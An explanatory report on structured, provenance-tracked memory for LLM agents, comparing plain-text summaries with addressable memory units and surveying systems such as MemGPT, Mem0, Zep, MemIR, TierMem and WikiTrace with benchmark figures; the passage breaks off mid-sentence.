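# Structured, inspectable and editable memory for LLM agents

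## What is agent memory, and what goes wrong when it is kept as plain text?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, using numerical weights set during training. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools (such as a web search or a booking system) and information stored from earlier work. Agent memory is this stored information, which is kept outside the model's weights in a memory store and stays available after a session ends. Many agents store it as ordinary prose. The alternative is to divide it into memory units, which are small pieces that a person or a program can find, check and change without changing the rest.

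### Why a model needs a store

The model keeps nothing between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the company's Claude models is stateless, so an application sends the whole conversation again with every request. The tenth reply in a chat can refer to the first message only because the application has sent that message again. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it would not be available to a user who returns a week later.

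The text an application sends has to fit in the model's context window, which holds all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of one million tokens (Anthropic, *Context windows*). Windows used to be far smaller. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the original GPT-4 had room for about 140 short messages and Llama 2 for about 60.

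Growth on that scale has made memory less urgent within a single chat, but it is still needed. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which developers call "context rot". *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out that a complete transcript also holds every version of a fact that has changed, so the model has to work out which one to use.

Suppose a user named Dana tells a travel assistant in one message that her office is in Leeds, and in another that she takes the train there. The agent, or a program running beside it, creates a memory by picking something out of the conversation and saving it to a store as a sentence, such as "Dana's office is in Leeds." Some weeks later, when Dana wants a hotel for a night when she is working late, the system searches the store and puts the best matches into the model's context window, a step called retrieval. The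 model uses them in a reply or a booking. When Dana's circumstances change, the system has to revise its memories by editing, merging or deleting them.

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this life cycle to three operations: formation, evolution and retrieval. In a simplified form of its notation, the agent's action is a = π(o, m, Q), where o is what the agent observes now, Q is the task, and m = R(M, o, Q) is the memory that the retrieval step R returns from the full store M. The action depends on M only through m, so a correct fact that retrieval misses has no more effect than a fact nobody wrote down. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this condition "memory blindness".

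Hu and colleagues also separate agent memory from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up in an outside collection of documents. That collection usually stays as its owners left it, but an agent builds its memory from its own interactions, so it can corrupt that memory by writing bad entries. They acknowledge that the boundary has blurred.

### The usual plain-text forms

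The simplest memory is a running summary. When a conversation fills the context window, MemGPT removes a batch of messages (for example, half of them), and the model writes a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. Each new summary is therefore partly a summary of the previous one, and a detail left out of one does not return in later ones. In tests by Packer and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier chats from a lossy summary and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full history.

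An agent that keeps overwriting its own notes can lose information quickly. *AMBER* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, tracked how long feedback from the environment, such as a notice that an action was invalid, stayed in memory. The feedback was still there in all runs after one step, in 25.6% after two, and in 0.8% after five. An agent that has lost the notice may try the invalid action again.

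Rewriting also changes the memories that are kept. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging by the model Gemma. The share that misplaced an event in time rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round, and the share that changed whether something was planned, uncertain or already real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The rounds also differed in other ways, including which records they covered, so these figures show a trend but don't isolate its cause. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example of a related problem, in which each rewrite makes a mild preference stronger until the agent acts against what the user wanted.

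A notes file is steadier than a summary inside a prompt, and anyone can open it and correct it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file of standing instructions written by people and also keeps its own notes. As AAIF describes it, a file accumulates current guidance, old decisions, duplicated facts and guesses over time, and a reader can see all of it without knowing which lines to trust. Changing one fact means finding every line that repeats it or depends on it.

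Other systems store passages of the raw conversation and search them by keyword or by similarity of meaning. *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the computing load that memory creates, notes that these systems build the store without a language model, only adding text and indexing it. This is the best of the plain-text forms for finding the sentence behind an answer, because it keeps the original wording. But one passage may contain several facts, none of which can be referenced individually. Old and new statements are also stored together, with nothing to mark which has replaced which.

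Counting is also hard. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "How many screenplays has Joanna written?" The conversation mentions her first screenplay, a later project and a recent work. A model given only the matching passages may count several mentions of one screenplay as several screenplays.

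### What the user said and what the model concluded

Jin and colleagues mainly object that flat text hides the difference between evidence and inference. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, from records that 80 users donated. In one case, a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but ChatGPT inferred this from a request and stored it as a fact.

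Most of the memories in that study were faithful. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o as an LLM judge (a language model that grades text), and it rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings may be unfair, since the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. More importantly for a reader of the store, inferences look the same as quotations.

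Agents also mistake their own suggestions for the user's wishes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking, and the user moves on without replying to the proposal. They tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, on two models each. Depending on the agent and model, the agents stored 22% to 65% of the ignored proposals and recorded 86% to 100% of those as fact. Users often respond to proposals with silence or a change of subject. In a sample of real chats, they explicitly accepted only 29 of 395 proposals.

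A third kind of error is recording an intention as an event. Liu and Zhao checked 400 memories written by two systems against the original conversations and found that 17% to 21%, depending on the set of conversations, lacked support even after a wider search of the history. One of the unsupported memories described a woman as actively building a sports academy that she only hoped to set up.

These errors also occur in memories that aren't written as paragraphs. ChatGPT's memories are separate entries that a user can delete one by one, and the memories that Liu and Zhao checked came with citations. Dividing text into units does not make a model's writing more accurate, but it can help a reader check a memory that seems wrong. How much it helps depends on what each unit contains.

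### Dana's memories in two forms

As plain text, the travel assistant's memory might read:

> Dana works in Leeds and commutes there by train. She likes hotels near Leeds station. When booking for her, look within ten minutes' walk of the station, choose a cancellable rate and send her the confirmation.

The same content as units looks like this. (The numbers skip because the store holds other units as well.)

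| Unit | Type | Content | Made from | Used to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | stated fact | Dana's office is in Leeds | message 1 | r3 |
| r2 | stated fact | Dana commutes to Leeds by train | message 2 | r3 |
| r3 | inference | Book hotels near Leeds station | r1, r2 | r6 |
| r6 | procedure | Search within ten minutes' walk of Leeds station, choose a cancellable rate, send the confirmation | r3 | nothing yet |

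Dana's two messages are source records, the unaltered originals. Units r3 and r6 are derived memories, because the agent made them from other memories. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to what models infer about them, makes the same distinction between facts that a system first extracts from messages and further claims that it then derives from those facts.

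The paragraph is quicker to read and easier to produce than the table, and it might work well for a user whose life never changes. But if Dana asks why the assistant keeps offering hotels by the station, she can't find the reason in the paragraph. It includes a preference for those hotels that she never stated, with no links to the messages behind it. In the table, a reader can trace r6 to r3, r3 to r1 and r2, and those to Dana's own words. This recorded history is the provenance of r6.

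Then Dana writes that she has moved to the Bristol office. Replacing "Leeds" with "Bristol" throughout the paragraph produces two claims that Dana never made, that she commutes to Bristol by train and that she likes hotels near the station there. With units, the new message contradicts r1, which becomes a stale memory (one that was valid and no longer is). The message also casts doubt on r2. The links lead to r3, which was based on both, and to r6, which was based on r3. A correction's cascade is the set of derived memories it reaches through links. The links show which memories somebody needs to reconsider, but not what should replace r3 (perhaps Dana now drives).

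An agent can still make mistakes after its stored memory is corrected. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents cases of what it calls state drift, in which the agent acts on an old fact even though the current one is in its context window.

### Four properties that "structured" runs together

People use the term "structured memory" for a table like Dana's. The term covers four features, and a system may have some without the others. A unit can have an identifier, such as r1, so that a person or program can open, edit or delete that unit alone. It can have a type, which distinguishes a stated fact from an inference or a procedure. It can also have source links to the messages or units it came from, and forward links to whatever the agent later made from it.

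Existing systems often have some of these features without others. A notes file with one heading for facts and another for guesses has rough types but no identifiers. ChatGPT's entries can be edited individually, but "User likes Nirvana" isn't marked as a guess. Dash and colleagues had to trace each entry through users' exported chat logs to find the message behind it. A store could also keep a source link for every unit without assigning types.

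A program can derive forward links from source links. If r3 records that it came from r1 and r2, the program can find everything that depends on r1 by searching the store for units that cite it. This works only if the agent recorded every source. If the agent used both r1 and r2 to write r3 but cited only r2, the search would miss r3 when r1 changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, recommends recording both where a memory came from and what it later influenced.

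A link can also be wrong. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) criticises an existing system in which a language model guesses the links between old and updated facts, with no stated confidence and no audit trail. One wrong link in that system corrupts a fact's history without warning.

Papers also use the word "flat" in different senses. Hu and colleagues use it for separate units with no explicit relations between them, so a numbered list of facts about Dana would count as flat. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) applies it to entries in chronological order, and *Choosing How to Remember* (2026) to loosely organised stores that rely on similarity search. Jin and colleagues use it for unstructured text. This report uses it in a similar sense, for free text whose parts have no stable identifiers, types or links. By this definition, the numbered list is not flat, though it still lacks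 three of the four properties.

### From two designs in 2023 to many

Some of these ideas appeared with the first LLM agents. *Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 characters run by a language model into a small simulated town. Each character had a list of entries called a memory stream. Each entry held a sentence, the time it was created and the time it was last used. To choose which entries to retrieve, the system scored each one for recency, importance and relevance, scaled each score to run from 0 to 1, and added the three together.

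Two or three times a simulated day, when enough important events had accumulated, the model drew conclusions and cited the numbered records behind each one. The stream stored each conclusion, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification", as a reflection with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections could cite earlier ones. This early design therefore already stored memories as separate objects, gave them types (observation, reflection, plan) and linked reflections to their sources.

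MemGPT came out later that year and was based on operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. It treated the context window as the fast memory. Part of the window held a fixed-size block of unstructured text for key facts about the user, which the LLM edited by calling functions. Older messages left the window but stayed in a searchable database. In the terms above, MemGPT had a flat working memory and a complete set of source records.

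Many more designs have appeared since. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a development from saving raw histories to correcting and refining them, and then to drawing general rules from many of them. Dana's r6 is similar to such a rule, though more modest. Some systems link notes to one another, and others keep a graph of dated facts. Zep, one of the graph systems, marks a contradicted link as invalid instead of deleting it, so the old state can still be inspected.

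*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (November 2026) describes a design that keeps the original evidence and lets the agent decide how to arrange topic documents on top of it. The software checks that references to the evidence are valid and that the structure is consistent, but it cannot guarantee that what the agent writes in the documents is correct or complete.

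## How is a conversation divided into units that can be addressed?

The units in Dana's table are clearly separated because a person divided them. An agent has to make its units from messages as they arrive, usually by asking a language model to pick out what is worth keeping. Systems ask the model for output in different formats, and the format affects whether a reader can later find where a memory came from or check whether Dana ever said it.

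### Facts, notes and dated relations

The simplest format is a list of separate facts. Mem0, a commercial memory service, reads a conversation in pairs of messages, usually one from the user and the reply to it. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, give a language model the pair, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation, and ask for the facts worth keeping. The earlier text lets the model work out what a word like "there" refers to. From Dana's message "I take the train there", it might write this record:

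> Dana commutes to Leeds by train.

The system also represents each fact's meaning as an embedding (a list of numbers) so it can search for facts similar to a question.

At first, Mem0 used a second model call to rewrite or delete older facts that a new one affected. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a new design that only adds facts, because rewriting had sometimes erased information that mattered later. When Dana moves, the new design adds "Dana's office is in Bristol" and keeps "Dana's office is in Leeds".

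The new design also stores what the agent says, such as a booking it confirms or a hotel it recommends, with the same weight as what the user says. On LongMemEval, a test of memory in chat assistants, accuracy on questions about the assistant's own statements rose from 46.4% to 98.2%, though Mem0 changed its search method at the same time. An agent should remember that it booked a flight, but if the record doesn't name the speaker, the agent could later mistake a hotel it recommended for one that Dana chose.

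A-MEM stores notes with more fields. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, took the idea from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked index cards. They write a note as m = {c, t, K, G, X, e, L}, where e is the embedding and the other fields might look like this for Dana:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| c, original text | "I take the train there." |
| t, time | 2 March, 09:14 |
| K, keywords | train, commute, Leeds |
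| G, tags | travel, work |
| X, context | Dana describes how she gets to her Leeds office |
| L, links | the note about Dana's office |

The model writes each note's keywords, tags and context. The system then finds the older notes whose embeddings are most similar to the new note's, and the model decides which of them to link to it. The model may also rewrite the keywords, tags and context of those older notes, replacing the previous version. Each note includes the original text, so a reader can compare the model's description with it. The links are less informative because they record only that two notes are related, not that one was the basis for the other.

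Zep, the graph system mentioned above, stores each fact as a relation between two entities, such as people, places or things. The example in Zep's *Context Graph overview* is "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", with Kendra and the shoes as entities and "loves" as the relation. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, attach four times to every relation. Two of them record when the fact was true in the world, and two record when the system added it and when it marked it invalid. Suppose Dana starts work in Leeds on 1 March and mentions it the next day. She moves to Bristol on 1 September but doesn't tell the assistant until 10 September:

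| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Relation | Dana – works in – Leeds |
| True in the world | 1 March to 1 September |
| Valid in the store | 2 March to 10 September |
| Source | message 1 |

With both pairs of dates, someone reviewing a Leeds hotel booking made on 5 September can see that the booking was wrong but that the agent could not have known. Zep also keeps the raw messages, with links from each fact to its source messages and from each message to the facts extracted from it.

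A system that stores facts in a graph, unlike one that keeps them in a list, has to decide whether "the Leeds office" and "Dana's office" are the same entity. Zep searches for similar names and then has a language model decide. Facts that involve more than two entities are also awkward to represent in a graph, so Zep may store the same fact on several relations.

As these papers describe them, none of the three formats marks whether Dana stated something or the model inferred it.

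### MemIR: evidence, cues and claims

Jin and colleagues' system, MemIR, separates the words of a conversation from a model's interpretation of them. It first groups the turns into pages and cuts each page into spans, which are verbatim pieces of text. A language model then marks three kinds of cue. A handle is an exact phrase that names a particular thing, a time cue is an expression such as "last Friday", and a pivot marks a sentence that records one concrete event, plan or change. The system uses the cues to find things later but doesn't treat them as facts.

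A claim is a sentence, written by the model, that makes sense on its own and cites one to three spans. Each cue or claim must cite at least one span of the original text and can't cite anything else as support. Jin and colleagues write this rule as ∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S, where sup(x) is the set of spans that support a cue or claim x, and S is the set of all spans.

Claims in MemIR can't cite other claims, so there is no direct way to record that the inference about Dana's hotels (r3) came from the facts r1 and r2. The inference could only cite the messages that r1 and r2 cite. StateMem, the design in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, can record the connection directly. Each of its units has an identifier, a priority, the turn and speaker it came from, and typed links to other units, including a "derived from" link.

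Jin and colleagues also instruct the model to write the underlying fact instead of "Dana said that...". This makes the claim easier to search, but a reader can no longer tell that it is based on what someone said.

When a question comes in, MemIR searches the claims, spans and cues by keyword, and the claims and spans by meaning. For each search that ranks an item among the top results, MemIR adds 1/(k + rank) to the item's score, where k is a constant. It then replaces each hit with the claims linked to it, a step called projection. For example, a hit on the handle "first screenplay" leads to the claims about that screenplay. MemIR discards any hit with no linked claim. This keeps stray text away from the answer, but if the model overlooked a detail when it wrote the claims, MemIR can find the exact sentence containing that detail and then discard it.

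MemIR groups the hits for each claim into a bundle. In the main LoCoMo tests, it kept the 32 highest-scoring bundles, reranked them with a second model and had a language model choose up to six. For each chosen bundle, the answering model receives a fact record with the claim's text, its supporting spans and cues, any time cues, and a label of "direct" or "support" for its role in the answer. The model is instructed to say so if the records don't contain enough evidence.

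### Counting Joanna's screenplays

The question of how many screenplays Joanna has written, where loose passages can lead a model to overcount, shows what these parts are for. With made-up messages, the units might be:

| Span | Cues | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| January: "I finished my first screenplay last Friday." | handle "first screenplay"; time "last Friday" | c1: Joanna finished her first screenplay last Friday. |
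| March: "I've started a script about two sisters." | handle "script about two sisters" | c2: Joanna started a script about two sisters. |
| May: "A studio turned down my script about the sisters." | handle "script about the sisters" | c3: A studio turned down Joanna's script about two sisters. |

With MemIR, a keyword hit on the January message and a hit on its handle both lead to c1, so they count as one piece of evidence. The answering model can also link c2 and c3 to the same script, so the answer is two.

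The answering model still has to make that connection itself. If Joanna had written "A studio turned down my latest one" in May, the model writing the claim would have been given only that page and a little of the pages on either side, which is not enough to identify the script she meant. Its instructions are to drop a claim with an unclear reference. If it kept "Joanna's latest screenplay" anyway, the answering model would have to guess between two and three.

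Updates raise a similar problem. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the search finds a plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. MemIR labels the later claim as direct evidence and keeps the earlier one for contrast, so the answering model receives both claims and a label showing which to use.

### How well MemIR performs

Jin and colleagues tested MemIR on BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 long conversations. With GPT-4.1-mini, MemIR averaged 48.26 points out of 100, and the next best system, SimpleMem, averaged 40.68. MemIR scored only 37.5 on questions that the conversation doesn't answer, where the right response is to decline, so it usually failed to decline. The next best system on those questions scored 25.0, a gap of about five questions if the ten question categories are equal in size.

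LoCoMo, the other test, has 1,540 questions about ten long conversations. The table gives the percentage of answers that an LLM judge accepted when the systems ran on two models.

| Question type | MemIR, GPT-4.1-mini | Best other system | MemIR, GPT-4.1 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop (one fact) | 89.5 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Multi-hop (several facts) | 70.2 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 75.2 |
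| Temporal | 84.6 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 81.9 |
| Open-domain | 61.9 | 60.4 | 58.7 | 55.2 |

MemIR scores highest except on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, like the screenplay count. Jin and colleagues conclude that their format organises evidence better but leaves the answering model to reason across claims. Weaker models do much worse with it. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 58.6 on temporal questions.

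These comparisons become outdated quickly. This test used Mem0's 2025 design, which answered 68.2% of the multi-hop questions correctly with GPT-4.1-mini. Mem0 reports 95.4% for its new design, but in a different setup, so the two figures can't be used to rank the formats.

Jin and colleagues also removed parts of MemIR one at a time. Without claims, the model had to work out the facts from retrieved passages, and it was harder to tell true information from merely relevant text. Without cues, people and dates were harder to tell apart. Without projection, text could reach the answer without a supporting claim, and without bundles, claims were no longer linked to their evidence. No variant kept the claims but dropped the rule about supporting spans, so these tests don't measure how much that rule contributes.

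### How large should a unit be?

Many systems divide a conversation into the smallest units that make sense. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that requires exactly one claim per unit, with its start and end turns. A message containing two claims produces two units that point to the same turn, so each claim is easy to edit.

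Splitting a record into smaller ones can remove a connection that is needed later. For example, "Dana commutes to Leeds by train" could become "Dana commutes by train" and "Dana commutes to Leeds". When Dana moves to Bristol, the second record is plainly out of date, but the first still looks true, even though Dana only said that she took the train to Leeds.

In *ContextFact*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured what systems lose when they write their memories. They gave a model the entire memory of each of seven systems, so that a failed search couldn't cause a wrong answer. On single-hop LoCoMo questions, the model did worse with each of the seven memories than with the original conversation, either because the memories lacked something or because the model couldn't use what they contained. Some loss is hard to avoid because, as *From Lossy to Verified* points out, a system compresses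 a conversation before the questions are known.

The next experiment used the unedited conversation and changed only how it was divided for searching. The answering model always received the same number of turns. Searching by overlapping groups of turns gave better accuracy on single-hop questions than searching by single turns. Groups of two found the largest share of the relevant turns, and wider groups brought no consistent improvement.

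*TiMem* (2026) seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' result. It made one memory from every 1, 2, 4 or 8 turns, and accuracy on LoCoMo fell as the segments grew, from a high of 75.3% with one turn. But TiMem used a model to rewrite the turns, while Huang and colleagues kept the original words. Both results fit the idea that a neighbouring turn helps a reader understand a message, but that condensing more turns into one memory loses detail.

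Storing a conversation's original wording can work better than storing records extracted from it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) changed only what the system stored, keeping the search and the answering model the same. Verbatim chunks of conversation beat extracted records by 15.9 points on LoCoMo and by 22.0 on a second test, though the system was worse at declining questions it couldn't answer when it used verbatim chunks. *Back to Basics* (2026) retrieves single unedited turns, on the grounds that longer units dilute relevant details.

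Huang and colleagues built each unit around one fact and included whatever a reader needs to understand it, such as a reason or an outcome, even if that came up several messages later. For Dana, a unit might be "Dana takes the train to her Leeds office because it has no parking." They then split these units into sentences, and separately into minimal facts, and compared all three versions with the same limit on how much text the model could read. The full units gave the best overall accuracy. Since all three versions came from the same memories, this is good evidence that the connections inside a unit are useful. However, longer units contain more to check when something changes.

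A memory system also has to rejoin separate facts when a question spans several of them. ContextFact does this by keeping an entry for each person, project or object, with links to the facts about it. A language model first matches entries across sessions, and later rereads the original messages to merge entries it failed to match or split ones it wrongly combined. This could settle which script Joanna meant by "my latest one". Supplying the complete entries improved multi-hop accuracy more than adding further facts did.

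Procedures are a reason to use larger units. *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits facts into single statements but keeps a whole sequence of actions together, filed under its goal. An agent that retrieved only one of the three steps in Dana's booking procedure (r6) would do the job badly.

Systems can keep the original text alongside the small units. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu et al., 2026) notes that this preserves context but takes more storage than a store built mainly on extracted facts, which can pass on any extraction errors.

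### What extraction gets wrong

Such mistakes are common. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) wrote long conversations for 20 invented users and listed the 14,948 memories that a system should take from them. Human checkers reviewed more than half of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct. The researchers could compare each system's memories with the list after every session, instead of judging only its final answers.

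Their examples show how errors arise. In one, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, and the system records that the user dislikes parrots. In another, the assistant wrongly recalls that friends named Linda and Mark supported the user. The user thanks the assistant but names the friends as Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. In a third, a user reports that their health has worsened to "poor", but the memory keeps an earlier improvement to "good".

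GPT-4o graded the results. All figures are percentages, and Zep has gaps because it offered no way to list the memories from one session.

| System | Expected memories found | Stored memories accurate | False suggestions ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 |
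| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 |

The false suggestions are things the assistant says that the user never confirms, like Mark's support. MemOS found the most memories but also accepted the most false suggestions, while Memobase ignored most of them but stored little useful information. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS. The graph version of Mem0 scored within about one point of the ordinary version on these measures, so putting the facts in a graph did little to improve extraction.

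About 86% of the Mem0 memories that matched an item on the list were accurate, compared with 61% of all the memories it stored. Most of its errors were therefore in memories that were not on the list. Updates failed mainly because they were never made. Chen and colleagues trace this to earlier failures to store information, since a system that never stored Dana's Leeds office has nothing to update when she moves. Fewer than 2% of updates were wrong, partly because so few were made.

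Newer extractors do much better on this test. *MemReader* (2026) trained two small models specifically to write memories, and the larger one found 96.6% of the expected memories, made 94.6% of the updates correctly and missed 5.1%. MemOS still gave the most accurate answers, so better extraction alone didn't produce the best results. An extractor that works well in one subject area may not work well in another. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a structured store's accuracy in one area was 60 points lower when a general language model did the extraction than when hand-tuned patterns did.

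Wrong memories do more damage than missing ones, because an altered fact looks like evidence, while a missing one may turn up elsewhere in the store. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory and traced their effect on its answers. Omitting a fact raised the rate of wrong answers from 3% to 28%, and altering one raised it from 2% to 45%. The agent quoted the altered record in 97% of the wrong answers that followed an alteration, and 80% of the altered records were still in memory when the conversation ended.

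### A source does not prove a claim

MemIR's rule requires a claim to cite a span, but not to follow from it. The claim "Dana likes hotels near Leeds station" could cite "I take the train there" and meet the rule, although Dana said nothing about hotels. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes memories with no basis in the conversation from inferences that stretch loosely related evidence too far. A rule about sources can help prevent the first error, but the second can have a genuine source. Zep's documentation likewise says that its links identify where a fact came from but don't guarantee that the fact is correct.

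Checking whether the claim follows is a separate task. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) breaks each memory into single facts and compares them with the original dialogue using natural language inference, a method for judging whether one text follows from another. A system would compare the claim about Dana's hotels with her message about the train, which it can do only if it has kept that message.

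## Can an agent check a memory against its source?

If the travel assistant has kept Dana's messages, it can open the one about the train and see that she never mentioned hotels. To do this, it needs a reason to check and a way to find the right message, such as a provenance record. One of the most detailed experiments on whether checking improves an agent's work is a 2026 test of a system called WikiTrace.

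### What a provenance record should hold

*From Agent Traces to Trust* lists what a system should save with each memory it writes: the type of source, the supporting evidence, the time, the agent that wrote the memory, the operation that produced it (such as summarising), a confidence level and a history of updates. For future systems it adds conflicts with other evidence and later uses. By mid-September, after Dana has mentioned her move to Bristol, the record for her hotel inference might look like this:

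| Field | Record for r3, "Book hotels near Leeds station" |
|---|---|
| Source | r1 and r2, from Dana's messages of 2 March |
| Operation | inference by the model |
| Writer | the travel assistant |
| Time | 2 March, 09:20 |
| Versions | 1: active, 2 March; 2: disputed, 10 September |
| Conflicts | Dana's message of 10 September about Bristol |
| Later uses | r6; the hotel booking of 5 September |

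*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) turns a similar list into a data format. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not itself an IETF standard. It is dated 19 July 2026 and expires on 20 January 2027.

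In their design, each memory has a permanent identifier and gets a new version identifier with every change. The system never overwrites an old version. A separate field holds the result of any review: unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected. Once somebody marks r3 as disputed, ordinary searches leave it out. "Corroborated" means only that supporting evidence or an authorised review exists, so a corroborated memory can still be false. The format also records the source's confidence separately from a later reviewer's, which would matter if Dana firmly stated a train time that the timetable contradicts.

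Some links in such a record deserve more trust than others. Software can log that r1 and r2 were in the context window when the model wrote r3, and anyone can confirm this from the log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats the model's own report that r1 was its source as the weakest kind of link. More detailed logging can't settle whether r1 supports r3, because that is a judgement about meaning.

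Later uses of a memory are also hard to record. *Memory Projection Records* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a record of exactly which pieces of memory a system delivered in response to a request. The record does not show whether the model used them, which would have to be estimated separately.

Few systems keep a record this complete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* rated seven memory systems, including MemGPT, A-MEM and Mem0's 2025 design, and found that none fully supported handling conflicts or checking memories against evidence.

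### Append-only logs

A version history is useful only if the old versions survive. An append-only log is a file to which software adds entries without changing or removing earlier ones. To work out what is in memory now, a program starts with an empty store and applies the entries in order. Dana's log might include:

> 2 March: add r1, "Dana's office is in Leeds", from message 1
>
> 2 March: add r3, "Book hotels near Leeds station", from r1 and r2
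>
> 10 September: mark r1 as out of date from 1 September

If the program stops at 5 September, it rebuilds the memory as it stood when the agent booked the Leeds hotel. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for long-running agents, works this way. It also logs every model call and tool use, so a person can trace a stored fact to the step that created it.

Replaying a long log takes time, so *ChronoMem* (2026) also saves complete snapshots of memory. These take more storage but let the system restore an earlier state quickly. A model called again during a replay might also give a different answer, so *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores the original responses from models and tools and reuses them.

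Whoever runs the system can still edit the file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes such edits visible with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data gives a different code. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If somebody changes "Leeds" to "Bristol" in the first entry, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, and a checking program reports where the mismatch is.

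Someone who controls the whole file could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, so an outside auditor would need a recent hash stored elsewhere. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no mention of protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed. Even an unaltered log can contain a memory that was false when it was recorded.

### Checking at writing and at reading

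Some systems check a memory before storing it. *MemGuard* extracts lessons from an agent's past runs and instructs the model to reject any lesson not supported by a passage from the run, much as MemIR requires a source for every claim. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a model to screen lessons, accepting at most five at a time. Each lesson must have support in the source runs, and the model is instructed to accept none rather than a mediocre one.

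These checks happen before anyone knows what the memory will be used for. *From Lossy to Verified* gives the example of a summary that reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences". The summary is true and has a source, but it doesn't help when the user asks whether a snack is safe.

TierMem, the system described in that paper, can go back to the source when answering a question. It stores the unaltered conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages it summarizes. A small model decides whether the retrieved summaries are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, TierMem opens the linked pages and then, if necessary, searches the others.

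On the LoCoMo conversations, TierMem went back to the pages for 39% of questions. It answered 85.1% of all questions correctly, compared with 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always used the pages. It took 6.8 seconds per question, compared with 17.2 when it always used the pages, and read 46% fewer tokens, counting those the small model read. However, when the pages would have corrected a poor answer, the small model failed to send the question back to them 28% of the time.

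In a further test, TierMem had no links and searched the pages by keyword. Overall accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%, and accuracy on the questions it sent back fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. So most of the improvement over summaries came from having the original text, and the links added a little more by helping the system find the right page.

### How WikiTrace links lessons to past runs

TierMem looks up facts in conversations. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the lessons an agent draws from its own attempts at tasks. These lessons are hard to get right because the only feedback on an attempt is whether it succeeded. If an agent fails after 20 actions, the model that writes the lesson has to guess which of them caused the failure.

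Their system, WikiTrace, keeps three layers:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw run | The task, the agent's reasoning and actions, what it observed, and whether it succeeded |
| Diagnosis | A model's account of the decisions behind the success or failure, with a supporting observation for each |
| Lessons | Up to three per run, each with what to do, when it applies, and the run it came from |

In WikiTrace, the raw runs are source records, and the diagnoses and lessons are derived memories. Each lesson links to its diagnosis and its raw run. WikiTrace processes every run separately and never merges, edits or deletes a lesson, so each lesson has exactly one source run. The disadvantage is that lessons can repeat or contradict each other, and the agent has to decide which to follow.

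When a new task begins, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three past runs most similar to the task. It can read the files behind the lessons but can't change them. Its instructions tell it to go back to a source run when:

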